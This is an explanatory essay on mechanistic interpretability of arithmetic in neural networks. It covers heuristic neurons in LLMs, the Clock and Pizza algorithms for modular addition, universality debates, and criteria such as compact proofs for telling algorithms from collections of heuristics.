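Sorting thousands of neurons by eye would be slow and subjective, so the team wrote a program to do it. Suppose the program is testing a neuron for the rule "result between 150 and 180", which 4,216 of the 45,451 subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 and no negative answer satisfy. It ranks all the problems by how strongly the neuron responds. For direct heuristics, it first multiplies each response by how much the neuron's output raises the right answer's score. The neuron counts as implementing the rule if at least 60% of the top 4,216 problems satisfy it.

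The program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule, but a match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the range from 150 to 180 would score about 9% on that rule, so a score of 60% is strong evidence. But an unrelated neuron would score about 50% on "the first number is even", because half of all problems satisfy it. The team set the threshold by hand, weighing false matches against missed ones, because nobody has a list of the true labels. The 91% also doesn't mean that the rules capture 91% of what the neurons do, since a neuron can pass while failing to respond to many of the problems it should respond to.

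### Removing the rules

In the first of two knockout experiments, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that matched a given rule, then tested the model on 100 problems that satisfied the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the problems that satisfied the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on the others. They suggest that it didn't fall further because some neurons miss some of the problems their rule covers, and because each problem activates several other rules that still support the right answer.

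For each problem in the second experiment, the team used the two numbers and the right answer to work out which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this did far more damage than removing the same number of random neurons from rules that didn't apply. This is the study's best evidence, because it means the labels can predict which neurons the model needs for a particular problem.

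Part of the contrast is built in, though, because a neuron whose rule doesn't apply is usually close to inactive, so removing it changes very little. An algorithm could also produce the same result if its neurons specialise. In the Pizza network that Yip and colleagues analysed, each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle, so removing the most responsive neurons for one sum should hurt that sum more than others. The experiments are stronger evidence against memorisation, because a neuron that responds to thousands of problems with results between 150 and 180 isn't storing the answer to any one of them.

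### Errors and training history

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems it got wrong, although a model that relies on heuristics would be expected to fail where few of them apply. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the right answer's score, and this total was slightly lower for the problems the model got wrong. So the model seems to have heuristics that apply to these problems, but they raise the right answer's score too little. This explanation is weak because the difference is small and the calculation leaves out the wrong answer that the model chose, which can score higher even when the right answer's score is high.

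The team also studied how the heuristics develop, using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that had the same role in the final model accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the team found no sign that the model had first relied on a different mechanism and later switched to heuristics.

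This is very different from grokking, in which a general solution replaces memorised answers as the main source of correct ones. But Pythia never became good at arithmetic, ending with 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, so its training history doesn't show whether a model that masters arithmetic keeps its heuristics. Llama3-70B is more relevant, and its results closely resemble those of Llama3-8B, with a strong knockout effect. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a more sophisticated collection of heuristics, but tests designed to find heuristics might miss an algorithm.

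A related limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns that people find easy to recognise. The neurons that matched no rule also affect the answers, and their plots have no clear pattern. Another limitation is that these models receive 226 as a single token, while the column addition that children learn works on one digit at a time. Models that read each digit separately might learn something closer to the school method.

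### The general thesis

*Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, an October 2024 LessWrong post by a user with the pen name Sodium, extends the idea to neural networks in general. In this picture, every layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. A heuristic can be as simple as looking up that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A network generalises by combining its heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training. Sodium proposes that when language models search or plan, they do so using heuristics.

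The second part of the post's title, "& A Bag of Heuristics is All You Need", makes a more ambitious claim, and Sodium is less confident about it. If larger models are more capable because they have learned more heuristics and more ways to combine them, then nobody currently knows the limits of what heuristics can do. But larger models could be improving partly because they learn something else. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* also warns that simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so we should expect to see more of them in the literature whether or not networks contain anything else.

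Other people use a similar picture to argue that language models are less impressive than they look. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes this view, which it describes as granting models at best "a broader array of complex heuristics based on shallow correlations". *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) contains a version about behaviour, which holds that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data include sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should then be a relatively better predictor of success for models than for people, which one could test with chess under slightly different rules. But the theory doesn't exclude algorithms until someone specifies how to measure similarity, because all sums are similar for a model with a general algorithm for addition.

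One can also think of a language model as a lookup table that contains short computations instead of answers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence, but each layer can run a huge number of computations in parallel. These computations all read from and write to the residual stream, so later ones can build on the output of earlier ones. A model that writes out its reasoning can also read its own results back and continue from there. Shallow parts can therefore produce long, complicated chains of reasoning. A shallow computation isn't necessarily a heuristic, since the Clock algorithm fits into a single layer.

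In *All of Sodium's Comments + Replies*, Sodium debated the thesis with another commenter, Noosphere89, who brought up shift ciphers. These replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". A shift of 13 is the most common, but a shift of 1 is the simplest. Noosphere89 argued that a model with only unconnected heuristics should do best on the most common shift. Accuracy does jump at 13, but it is also much higher at 1 than this would predict, which suggests that the model has a noisy general method as well. Sodium replied that a combination of heuristics could produce the same behaviour, such as rules that move a letter by one place and a limited ability to chain them together. That would explain the results, but repeating a simple step as many times as needed is also a standard example of an algorithm. Another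 commenter, Jeremy Gillen, thought the definition of a heuristic was too loose to test, and Sodium conceded that the hypothesis doesn't make many concrete predictions yet.

### Why gradient descent might produce heuristics

One argument for expecting heuristics is that gradient descent works differently from natural selection. Mutations are random, and selection acts on how well an organism does over its whole lifetime. A general ability, such as being able to learn, benefits the organism every time it is used, so selection can favour it strongly. Each step of gradient descent averages the small weight changes that would most improve the network's answers on individual training examples. It doesn't favour a change that would make the current answers slightly worse, even if that change would be valuable as part of a better method. Training should therefore tend to produce local rules that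 improve answers immediately.

The averaging also weakens this conclusion. A change that helps all 1,000 examples in a set reduces the average loss 1,000 times as much as one that helps a single example by the same amount. Gradient descent therefore also favors general changes, as long as they help immediately. It also adjusts all the weights at once, while a mutation usually has to be useful by itself to spread through a population. That might let a network develop several parts of an algorithm together, although every small step still has to reduce the loss.

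Gradient descent also differs less from evolution than it seems. When mutations are small, mutating at random and keeping the best result follows the gradient on average, with some noise. Natural selection has also mostly produced animals with fairly narrow abilities, so humans may be a poor guide to what it favours.

Gradient-based training can find an algorithm, as it did in the modular addition networks, so the argument can establish at most a tendency toward heuristics. Modular addition may be unusually favourable, because each frequency in the Clock algorithm supports the right answer for every pair of numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, narrow rules also reduce the loss immediately. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 possible answers to 226 − 68 has a loss of 6.9. Knowing that the result is between 150 and 180 cuts the loss to 3.4, and knowing that it also ends in 8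 leaves three candidates and a loss of 1.1.

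## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

The Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found would be weak evidence about training in general if it appeared only under one set of design choices. If a small change to the network produced an unrelated method, or several imperfect methods running side by side, understanding one network would help very little with understanding the next.

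The universality hypothesis holds that different networks develop similar internal parts when they train on similar tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Under strong universality, every network learns the same parts, while under weak universality, networks share underlying principles but each fills in the details somewhat arbitrarily. Modular addition is a counterexample to the strong version, since networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different frequencies. The dispute is therefore mostly about the weak version.

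### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenged even weak universality. They compared two one-layer transformers that they had trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and they concluded that it used the Clock algorithm. In the other, they fixed attention to give every position the same weight. Although attention can't multiply under this restriction and the MLP receives only the average of the two numbers' embeddings, the network still learned to add perfectly.

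Averaging two points on a circle gives the midpoint between them, which usually lies inside the circle. If the points are at angles *x* and *y*, the midpoint's coordinates are

*½(cos x + cos y) = cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)*

*½(sin x + sin y) = cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)*

The second factor in each line gives a direction, which is half the sum of the two angles. The first factor gives the distance from the centre, and a negative value puts the midpoint on the opposite side. Here are the midpoints for the four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7:

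| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 5 and 4 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 6 and 3 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The network has to double a midpoint's angle to get the answer. Doubling 51.4° gives 102.9°, the position of 2, and doubling 231.4° gives the same position after a full turn.

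The network can double an angle using absolute values, which it can build from pairs of neurons because |*u*| = max(0, *u*) + max(0, −*u*). For every angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. If the midpoint has coordinates (*u*, *v*), then |*u*| − |*v*| approximates the cosine of the sum, and (|*u* + *v*| − |*u* − *v*|)/√2 approximates its sine. Both results are scaled down by a factor equal to the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 5 and 4, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), and the formulas give the point (−0.14, 0.79), which is at 100°, close to the right position. Yip and colleagues later worked out that trained networks use more neurons and approximate the doubling more accurately.

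The resulting scores are

*logit(c) ∝ Σ<sub>k</sub> |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)*

Without the first factor, this is the Clock's formula. That factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle, as 6 and 3 are in the table. With a modulus of 12, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so no later step can tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart using that circle alone.

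### Tests that separate the two

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the algorithm in a trained network. They measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to its variation among all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. They also checked whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the second's. The effects should match in the Pizza algorithm, because only the average of the embeddings matters, but they usually differ in the Clock algorithm, where the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

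| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Relative variation among pairs with the same difference | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity between the effects of changing each embedding | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91% | 100% |

For the last row, the team kept only the three main circles in the embeddings. With only one circle, the network with constant attention got 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. For each of the three circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

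The network also had three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main circles. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on the matching weaker circle, so the weaker circle works best for the pairs that the main circle handles worst. The weaker circles by themselves were right only 17% of the time, but the network needed all six circles for perfect accuracy. This looks a lot like a collection of heuristics, since the network adds up several flawed methods that compensate for one another's errors, but one formula predicts where each method will fail.

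### From Pizza to Clock, and networks that fit neither

To find out what determines the choice, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

*attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention*

Networks with a low α mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high α mostly learned the Clock. The changeover was fairly sharp and came at a higher α in wider networks. The team thinks this is because a wider MLP can do more, while each attention weight is still a single number. Networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

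However, this picture includes only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The team plotted the other embeddings and found lines and looping three-dimensional curves, but left these non-circular solutions for later work. If most networks did use unknown methods, that would be a bigger problem for universality than the difference between the Clock and the Pizza.

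*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a less worrying explanation. The axes of these plots are the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The plot shows a circle if both axes belong to the same frequency and a looping curve if they belong to different frequencies, but the embeddings consist of sines and cosines in both cases. The paper demonstrates this in a network trained on addition modulo 91.

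This explains the strange shapes but probably not the percentages, because the measure Zhong and colleagues used to exclude networks scores each direction separately. A direction that is a pure wave gets the maximum score whatever the frequencies of the other directions, so a network fails only if some directions mix frequencies or aren't waves. Mixed directions could still come from the same kind of algorithm, but that would need to be checked.

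### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

A separate dispute began when researchers moved from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One member changes nothing, as 0 does in addition, and every member has a partner that undoes it. When combining three members in a row, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

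Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks handle all such groups with a generalised version of the Clock algorithm. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations of the plane. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each candidate answer *c*, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This total is largest for the identity matrix, the matrix that changes nothing, and a correct *c* produces that matrix. For rotations, the total is 2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is twice the Clock's score.

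In the main network studied in "A Toy Model of Universality", which learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the output scores. One uses a single number to record whether a rearrangement is even or odd, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the part of the neurons' output that matched the product of the four-by-four matrices raised the loss from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Networks trained on seven groups showed the same general pattern, but which representations they used, and how many, varied with the random seed. The results were presented as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

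*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and architecture but reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and combining each of its members with the same element of the larger group produces a coset. Modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a subgroup, and its cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The rearrangements that leave the object in place 5 unmoved also form a subgroup, and those that move that object to place 1 form one of that subgroup's cosets.

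The neurons in these networks detect whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two rearrangements together move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first moves the object from place 5 to some place *i*, and the second moves whatever is in some place *j* to place 1. The object therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when *i* = *j*. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the first rearrangement contributes 2*i* − 6 to the neuron and the second contributes 6 − 2*j*:

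*(2i − 6) + (6 − 2j) = 2(i − j)*

The total is zero if the object reaches place 1. A positive total activates the neuron, which rules out every answer that moves the object to place 1. The neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to handle them. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and knowing which apply is enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

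Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs did no harm, because opposite contributions still cancel. When they replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, so that negative totals also activated a neuron, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this. They also found no sign that the MLP multiplies matrices, except in the one-number case, and showed that neurons organised around cosets would produce most of the patterns Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

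Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that reconciles much of the two accounts. The weights come from representations, as Chughtai and colleagues thought, but the network applies the representations' matrices to a small set of vectors, and each matrix only reorders that set. For rearrangements of four objects, for example, the vectors can form the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron's input from one rearrangement can therefore take only a few values, and it is the same for all members of a coset, as Stander and colleagues had found.

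Wu and colleagues also devised a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, ideally in less time than checking all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to check every pair. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, since the proof may be too crude, but more than half of the networks still lack a verified explanation. The two earlier teams disagreed even though they could run every possible input through a tiny network, which is a reason for caution about explanations of larger ones.

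### The Chinese remainder theorem as a shared template

McCracken and colleagues argue that these disputes arise from comparing networks in too much detail. They propose that networks trained on modular addition all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about breaking a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones.

Take a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13. The theorem says that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number modulo 91. To add 50 and 51, one can work with the remainders alone. Modulo 7 they are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13 they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 after removing 13. The answer must therefore be in both of these lists:

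- Remainder 3 after division by 7: 3, **10**, 17, 24, 31, …
- Remainder 10 after division by 13: **10**, 23, 36, 49, 62, …

The only number below 91 in both lists is 10, which is 101 modulo 91. Each list is a coset, and the method finds the answer by intersecting them. A network can represent these cosets with waves. At frequency 13, a wave repeats every 7 numbers, so a neuron with that frequency gives the same output for 3, 10 and 17.

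This doesn't work exactly for 59 or 113, which are prime, but a neuron can still respond almost equally to several numbers. At frequency 14 with a modulus of 113, adding 8 to a number moves it around the circle to within 3.2° of where it started, so 0, 8, 16 and 24 are all within 10° of one another. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their template, a network uses a handful of frequencies, and its neurons at each frequency support various approximate cosets that contain the answer. Adding up their outputs works as a soft version of the intersection, in which the right answer gets the most support overall.

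The Clock and the Pizza would both implement this template. To test it, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. In much of this range, all ten networks trained with the same settings kept 100% accuracy. Simple waves in *a* and *b* were enough for the first layer of every architecture, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

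### How many frequencies a network needs

The template also leads to an estimate of how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, so that the right answer scores *m*. McCracken and colleagues estimate that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer will lead every wrong one by more than δ*m* if

*m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)*

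where *n* is the modulus. For a modulus of 113, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, this gives

*(9.45 + 3.22) / (3.45 − 1) ≈ 5.2*

so six frequencies are enough. The number grows very slowly with the modulus. For a modulus of one million and the same settings, it is only 13.

For comparison, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with a modulus of 113 used between three and nine frequencies. Networks can work with fewer than six because the frequencies they learn need not be random. In the main network, the right answer's lead is 0.48 per frequency, while the estimate requires only 0.1. McCracken and colleagues also found that networks tend not to learn certain combinations. For example, those that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4.

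The close agreement with six is weak evidence. The team calls the derivation a heuristic. It uses an approximation that is poor for large angles, and its result depends on the settings. For example, a success probability of 0.5 and a margin parameter of about 0.16 would give five. The slow growth in the number of frequencies is a better test. When the team tried moduli from 3 to 4,999 with plain MLPs, that number closely followed a logarithmic curve.

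MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings are an exception. They learn all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies, where p is the modulus. Adding either an embedding table or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### The shapes inside Clock and Pizza networks

Several of the same researchers claim in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the Clock and Pizza networks are even more alike. They studied the shape that the inputs to all neurons of one frequency together form over all pairs of numbers. If each neuron has the same phase for both numbers, the shape is a flat disc, the same one that contains the Pizza's midpoints. If the two phases are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two numbers' angles separate.

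The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59. The networks with constant and ordinary attention mostly had discs, while MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side had tori. They also found a disc in the original Clock network from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the Clock algorithm, in which attention adds the angles before the MLP, doesn't occur naturally. Because the disc is a flattened version of the torus, they regard all four types as doing the same calculation in different ways.

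This conclusion seems too strong. Nanda and colleagues traced products at two of their network's five frequencies to particular attention heads. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a signal that already depends on the sum, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. How similar the two types of transformer appear also depends on the measurement. When compared by where their neurons respond most strongly, they were only 0.03 apart, against 0.29 for the most different pair of architectures. When compared by the effect of changing one embedding at a time, they were 0.78 apart, against a largest gap of 1.35. In the ordinary networks, the MLP probably does most of the multiplying and attention does some of it.

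### How much the shared template explains

The template fits so many networks partly because its terms are loosely defined. An approximate coset can be any size, and a single wave is positive for about half of the numbers, so a neuron's set may contain 56 of the 113 values. As McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem that neurons activate on approximate cosets follows almost immediately from the assumption that they are waves. They also count opposite results as support. With a modulus of 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which the team took as a sign that networks tend toward the real theorem. With a modulus of 91, networks had no such preference, which the team took as a sign that exact and approximate cosets work the same way.

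The testable claim is that neurons' inputs follow waves, mostly with one frequency each, and that a few frequencies are enough. This has held up well in other work. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task has a neuron whose input almost perfectly matches a theoretical wave of frequency 11. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), training gradually removed all but one frequency from each neuron in a two-layer network. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

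It also makes sense for networks to share a general form but differ in the details. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that single-frequency neurons with random phases add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as their number grows, if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Very many networks satisfy this condition. He et al. found similar flexibility in trained networks, which still added perfectly when the neurons' usual function was replaced with various others.

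Most of the modular addition networks that researchers have studied in detail combine waves at several frequencies, and nobody has shown that the non-circular ones do something unrelated. This is enough evidence that the Clock was not an accident. But understanding one network isn't enough to understand another. To predict which sums will fail after one circle is damaged, a researcher still has to know whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza, and which frequencies it has.

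The case for universality is weaker beyond modular addition. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, based on their own results and those of Stander and colleagues for permutations, but they haven't tested the groups in between. These tasks also have exact symmetries that favour a few natural features, and ordinary language has nothing comparable. Even within modular addition, the template is closer to a collection of heuristics than its name suggests, because the answer again comes from the overlap of many loose sets.

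## How to tell an algorithm from a collection of heuristics

A neuron that is active when a result ends in a particular digit fits both descriptions. For Nikankin and colleagues, such a pattern is a narrow rule. But a number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, and a network can detect that remainder with a Fourier feature of period 10, a wave that repeats every ten numbers. If *s* is the result, this neuron is active only when *s* ends in 8:

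*activation = max(0, cos(36° × (s − 8)) − 0.81)*

The cosine is 1 for results that end in 8 and 0.809 for those that end in 7 or 9, which is just too low to activate the neuron.

Suppose a network has ten of these neurons, one for each digit *d*, and each one, when active, changes the score of every answer *c* in proportion to cos(36° × (*c* − *d*)). Only the neuron for the last digit of *s* is active, so together the ten give answer *c* a score proportional to cos(36° × (*c* − *s*)), which is the Clock algorithm's score at a period of 10. The ten neurons, each a narrow rule, together carry out one step of a trigonometric procedure.

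Digit rules can also be written as sums of waves. For example, a detector that equals 1 for results ending in 8 and 0 for all others is the sum of a constant and five waves, with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Fourier analysis of a set of digit rules will therefore show sharp peaks at these periods, even if nothing in the network adds angles. A researcher cannot tell which description is better from these peaks or from a plot that looks like a digit rule.

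### Possible criteria

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman proposes identifying a program by its composition from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, as a logic gate does. A piece that took all the inputs might just be a lookup table. The Clock network is compositional in this sense, because it looks up waves, multiplies them in pairs and adds up scores. But so is a collection of heuristics, since a rule about size and a rule about the last digit each use only part of the information. Even a lookup table can meet the criterion if its pieces are small enough. For addition modulo 113, 12,769 gates would be enough, each of which checks for one pair of numbers and raises the score of one answer. The criterion excludes such a table only if it also limits the number of pieces.

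Limiting the length of the description would help distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics. Writing down the answer table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, while the Clock's formula needs five frequencies and five coefficients. However, "add and take the remainder" is shorter still, and it describes a network that has memorised the whole table equally well. Furman would say that the memorising network and the Clock network run different programs with the same outputs, so the short description has to cover the mechanism as well as the answers.

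Brevity is also a matter of degree. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons per operation. If one short rule summed up each neuron, their heuristics would also be much shorter than a table of answers for all 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. And a short description may be impossible to read. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a LessWrong essay, points out that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because anyone who saw a pattern in it could use that pattern to compress it further.

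A better criterion is whether the description gives a reason for success on unseen inputs. The Clock has one: cos(*x* + *y* − *z*) is largest when *z* equals *x* + *y*, whether or not the pair appeared in training. But a collection of heuristics can have one as well. Take these 23 made-up rules, each of which adds one point to every answer it covers:

- ten rules for the ranges 0 to 29, 30 to 59 and so on up to 270 to 299
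- ten rules for the last digit
- three rules for the remainder after division by 3

The last digit and the remainder after division by 3 together determine the remainder after division by 30, and each range contains exactly one number with that remainder. For any result from 0 to 299, the right answer therefore gets three points and every other answer gets at most two. I would call this an algorithm, although every part of it is a heuristic. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found are much less orderly. Many miss some of the problems their rule covers, and nobody has shown that the other neurons always make up for it.

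These criteria apply to the description, and a neat description may still be wrong about the network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two internal representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention. Researchers therefore edit the network and check whether its behavior changes as the description predicts. Nanda and colleagues did this for the Clock, and Nikankin and colleagues did it for their heuristics.

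A badly chosen intervention, however, can give results that fit both descriptions. Removing the neuron for results ending in 8 should damage those results whether the neuron is an independent rule or part of a trigonometric procedure. A more informative experiment would apply a 36° shift to the period-10 wave in the neurons' input. If all ten neurons depend on that wave, each should respond to the digit next to its usual one, and the last digit of the model's answers should shift by one. If each neuron gets its information separately, there is no reason to expect their responses to shift together.

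Even good experiments may not cleanly separate algorithms from collections of heuristics. Furman argues that a network's weights can change gradually from values that clearly implement one program to values that clearly implement another. The network's behaviour also changes smoothly, so there is no natural point at which the program switches. Measuring how closely a network follows a procedure would then be more useful than labelling it "algorithm" or "heuristics".

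### Neurons as slices of an integral

Yip and colleagues provide such a measure for the MLP of networks that use the Pizza algorithm. In their account, each neuron supplies one of the thin rectangles that together approximate an integral. If *s* is the angle of the sum and *t* the angle of a candidate answer, the neurons that share a frequency contribute

*Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> max(0, cos(s/2 + φ<sub>i</sub>)) cos(t + 2φ<sub>i</sub>)*

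to the answer's score, leaving out a factor that is the same for all of them. The width of neuron *i*'s rectangle is *w<sub>i</sub>*, its input weights set the angle φ<sub>i</sub>, and the last factor comes from its output weights. If the rectangles cover a full turn, their total is close to the integral's value, ⅔ cos(*s* − *t*).

The MLP receives only *s*/2, half the angle of the sum. The angle is doubled by the absolute value in max(0, *u*) = ½*u* + ½|*u*|. The ½*u* part adds nothing to the integral, because it goes through one cycle per turn while the output weights go through two, so their product averages to zero. But |cos *x*| also goes through two cycles per turn, and its largest wave, apart from a constant, is (4/(3π)) cos 2*x*. Substituting *s*/2 + φ for *x* in cos 2*x* gives cos(*s* + 2φ), which contains the full angle of the sum. Multiplying this by cos(*t* + 2φ) and integrating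 over φ leaves a multiple of cos(*s* − *t*), the required score.

In the main network, which adds modulo 59, the neurons of frequency 12 are on average about 3° apart. At each of the network's four frequencies, the sum over neurons differs from the integral by only 3 to 5%. Each of these neurons, taken alone, looks like a crude heuristic, since it is active for about half of all angles and raises the scores of about half of the answers. But a single formula, which holds for the whole group, predicts the angle at which a neuron writes from the angle at which it reads. Independent rules would not need to be related in this way.

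The fit is weaker across all the trained networks, though the integral still describes most of them well. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron except the mostly constant ones had the same main frequency in its input and output. Among these 100 networks, 78 closely followed the doubling rule at all their frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced angles. The sum came within 10% of the integral in 82% of the cases the team checked in these 100 networks.

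The main network's scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98% of the variation explained against 86%, even though its attention is constant and so can't multiply. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weak second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Like the weaker circles that Zhong and colleagues found, the second wave helps most with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. It adds a term proportional to −cos(*x* − *y*) cos(*s* − *t*), where *x* and *y* are the two numbers' angles, and −cos(*x* − *y*) reaches its maximum of 1 for opposite numbers. An analysis that dismissed the second wave as noise would predict errors that the network doesn't make.

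### Grading explanations with proofs

Yip and colleagues also used the integral to prove an upper bound on the MLP's error without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The curve's height changes by at most 2 per radian, so they could bound the rectangles' error from the neurons' angles and widths alone. The bounds were loose, at 48 to 70% of the integral's typical size, but any bound below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of the MLP's behavior.

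This way of grading an explanation comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. For the input 50, 49, 20, 10, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score.

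As Wu and colleagues later did for permutation networks, the team turned this explanation into programs that prove a minimum accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the program has to assume the worst about that part. The researchers compared 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
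| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Split the network into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use what the paths compute | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many values one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions are correct. The second strategy saves so much work because the team proved that it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also right when the other numbers are mixed.

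Compact proofs combine several of the criteria. A short proof requires a short description, and its guarantee covers every input, including those not seen in training. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of about the same length, the guarantee was usually better when the network's attention was closer to the simple pattern in their explanation. The method therefore favors explanations that are accurate as well as short.

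Proof length could in principle put algorithms and heuristics on one scale. The 23 rules above can be proved correct in a few lines. If a network had thousands of uneven rules that happened to cover one another's gaps, a proof might have to check the problems almost one by one.

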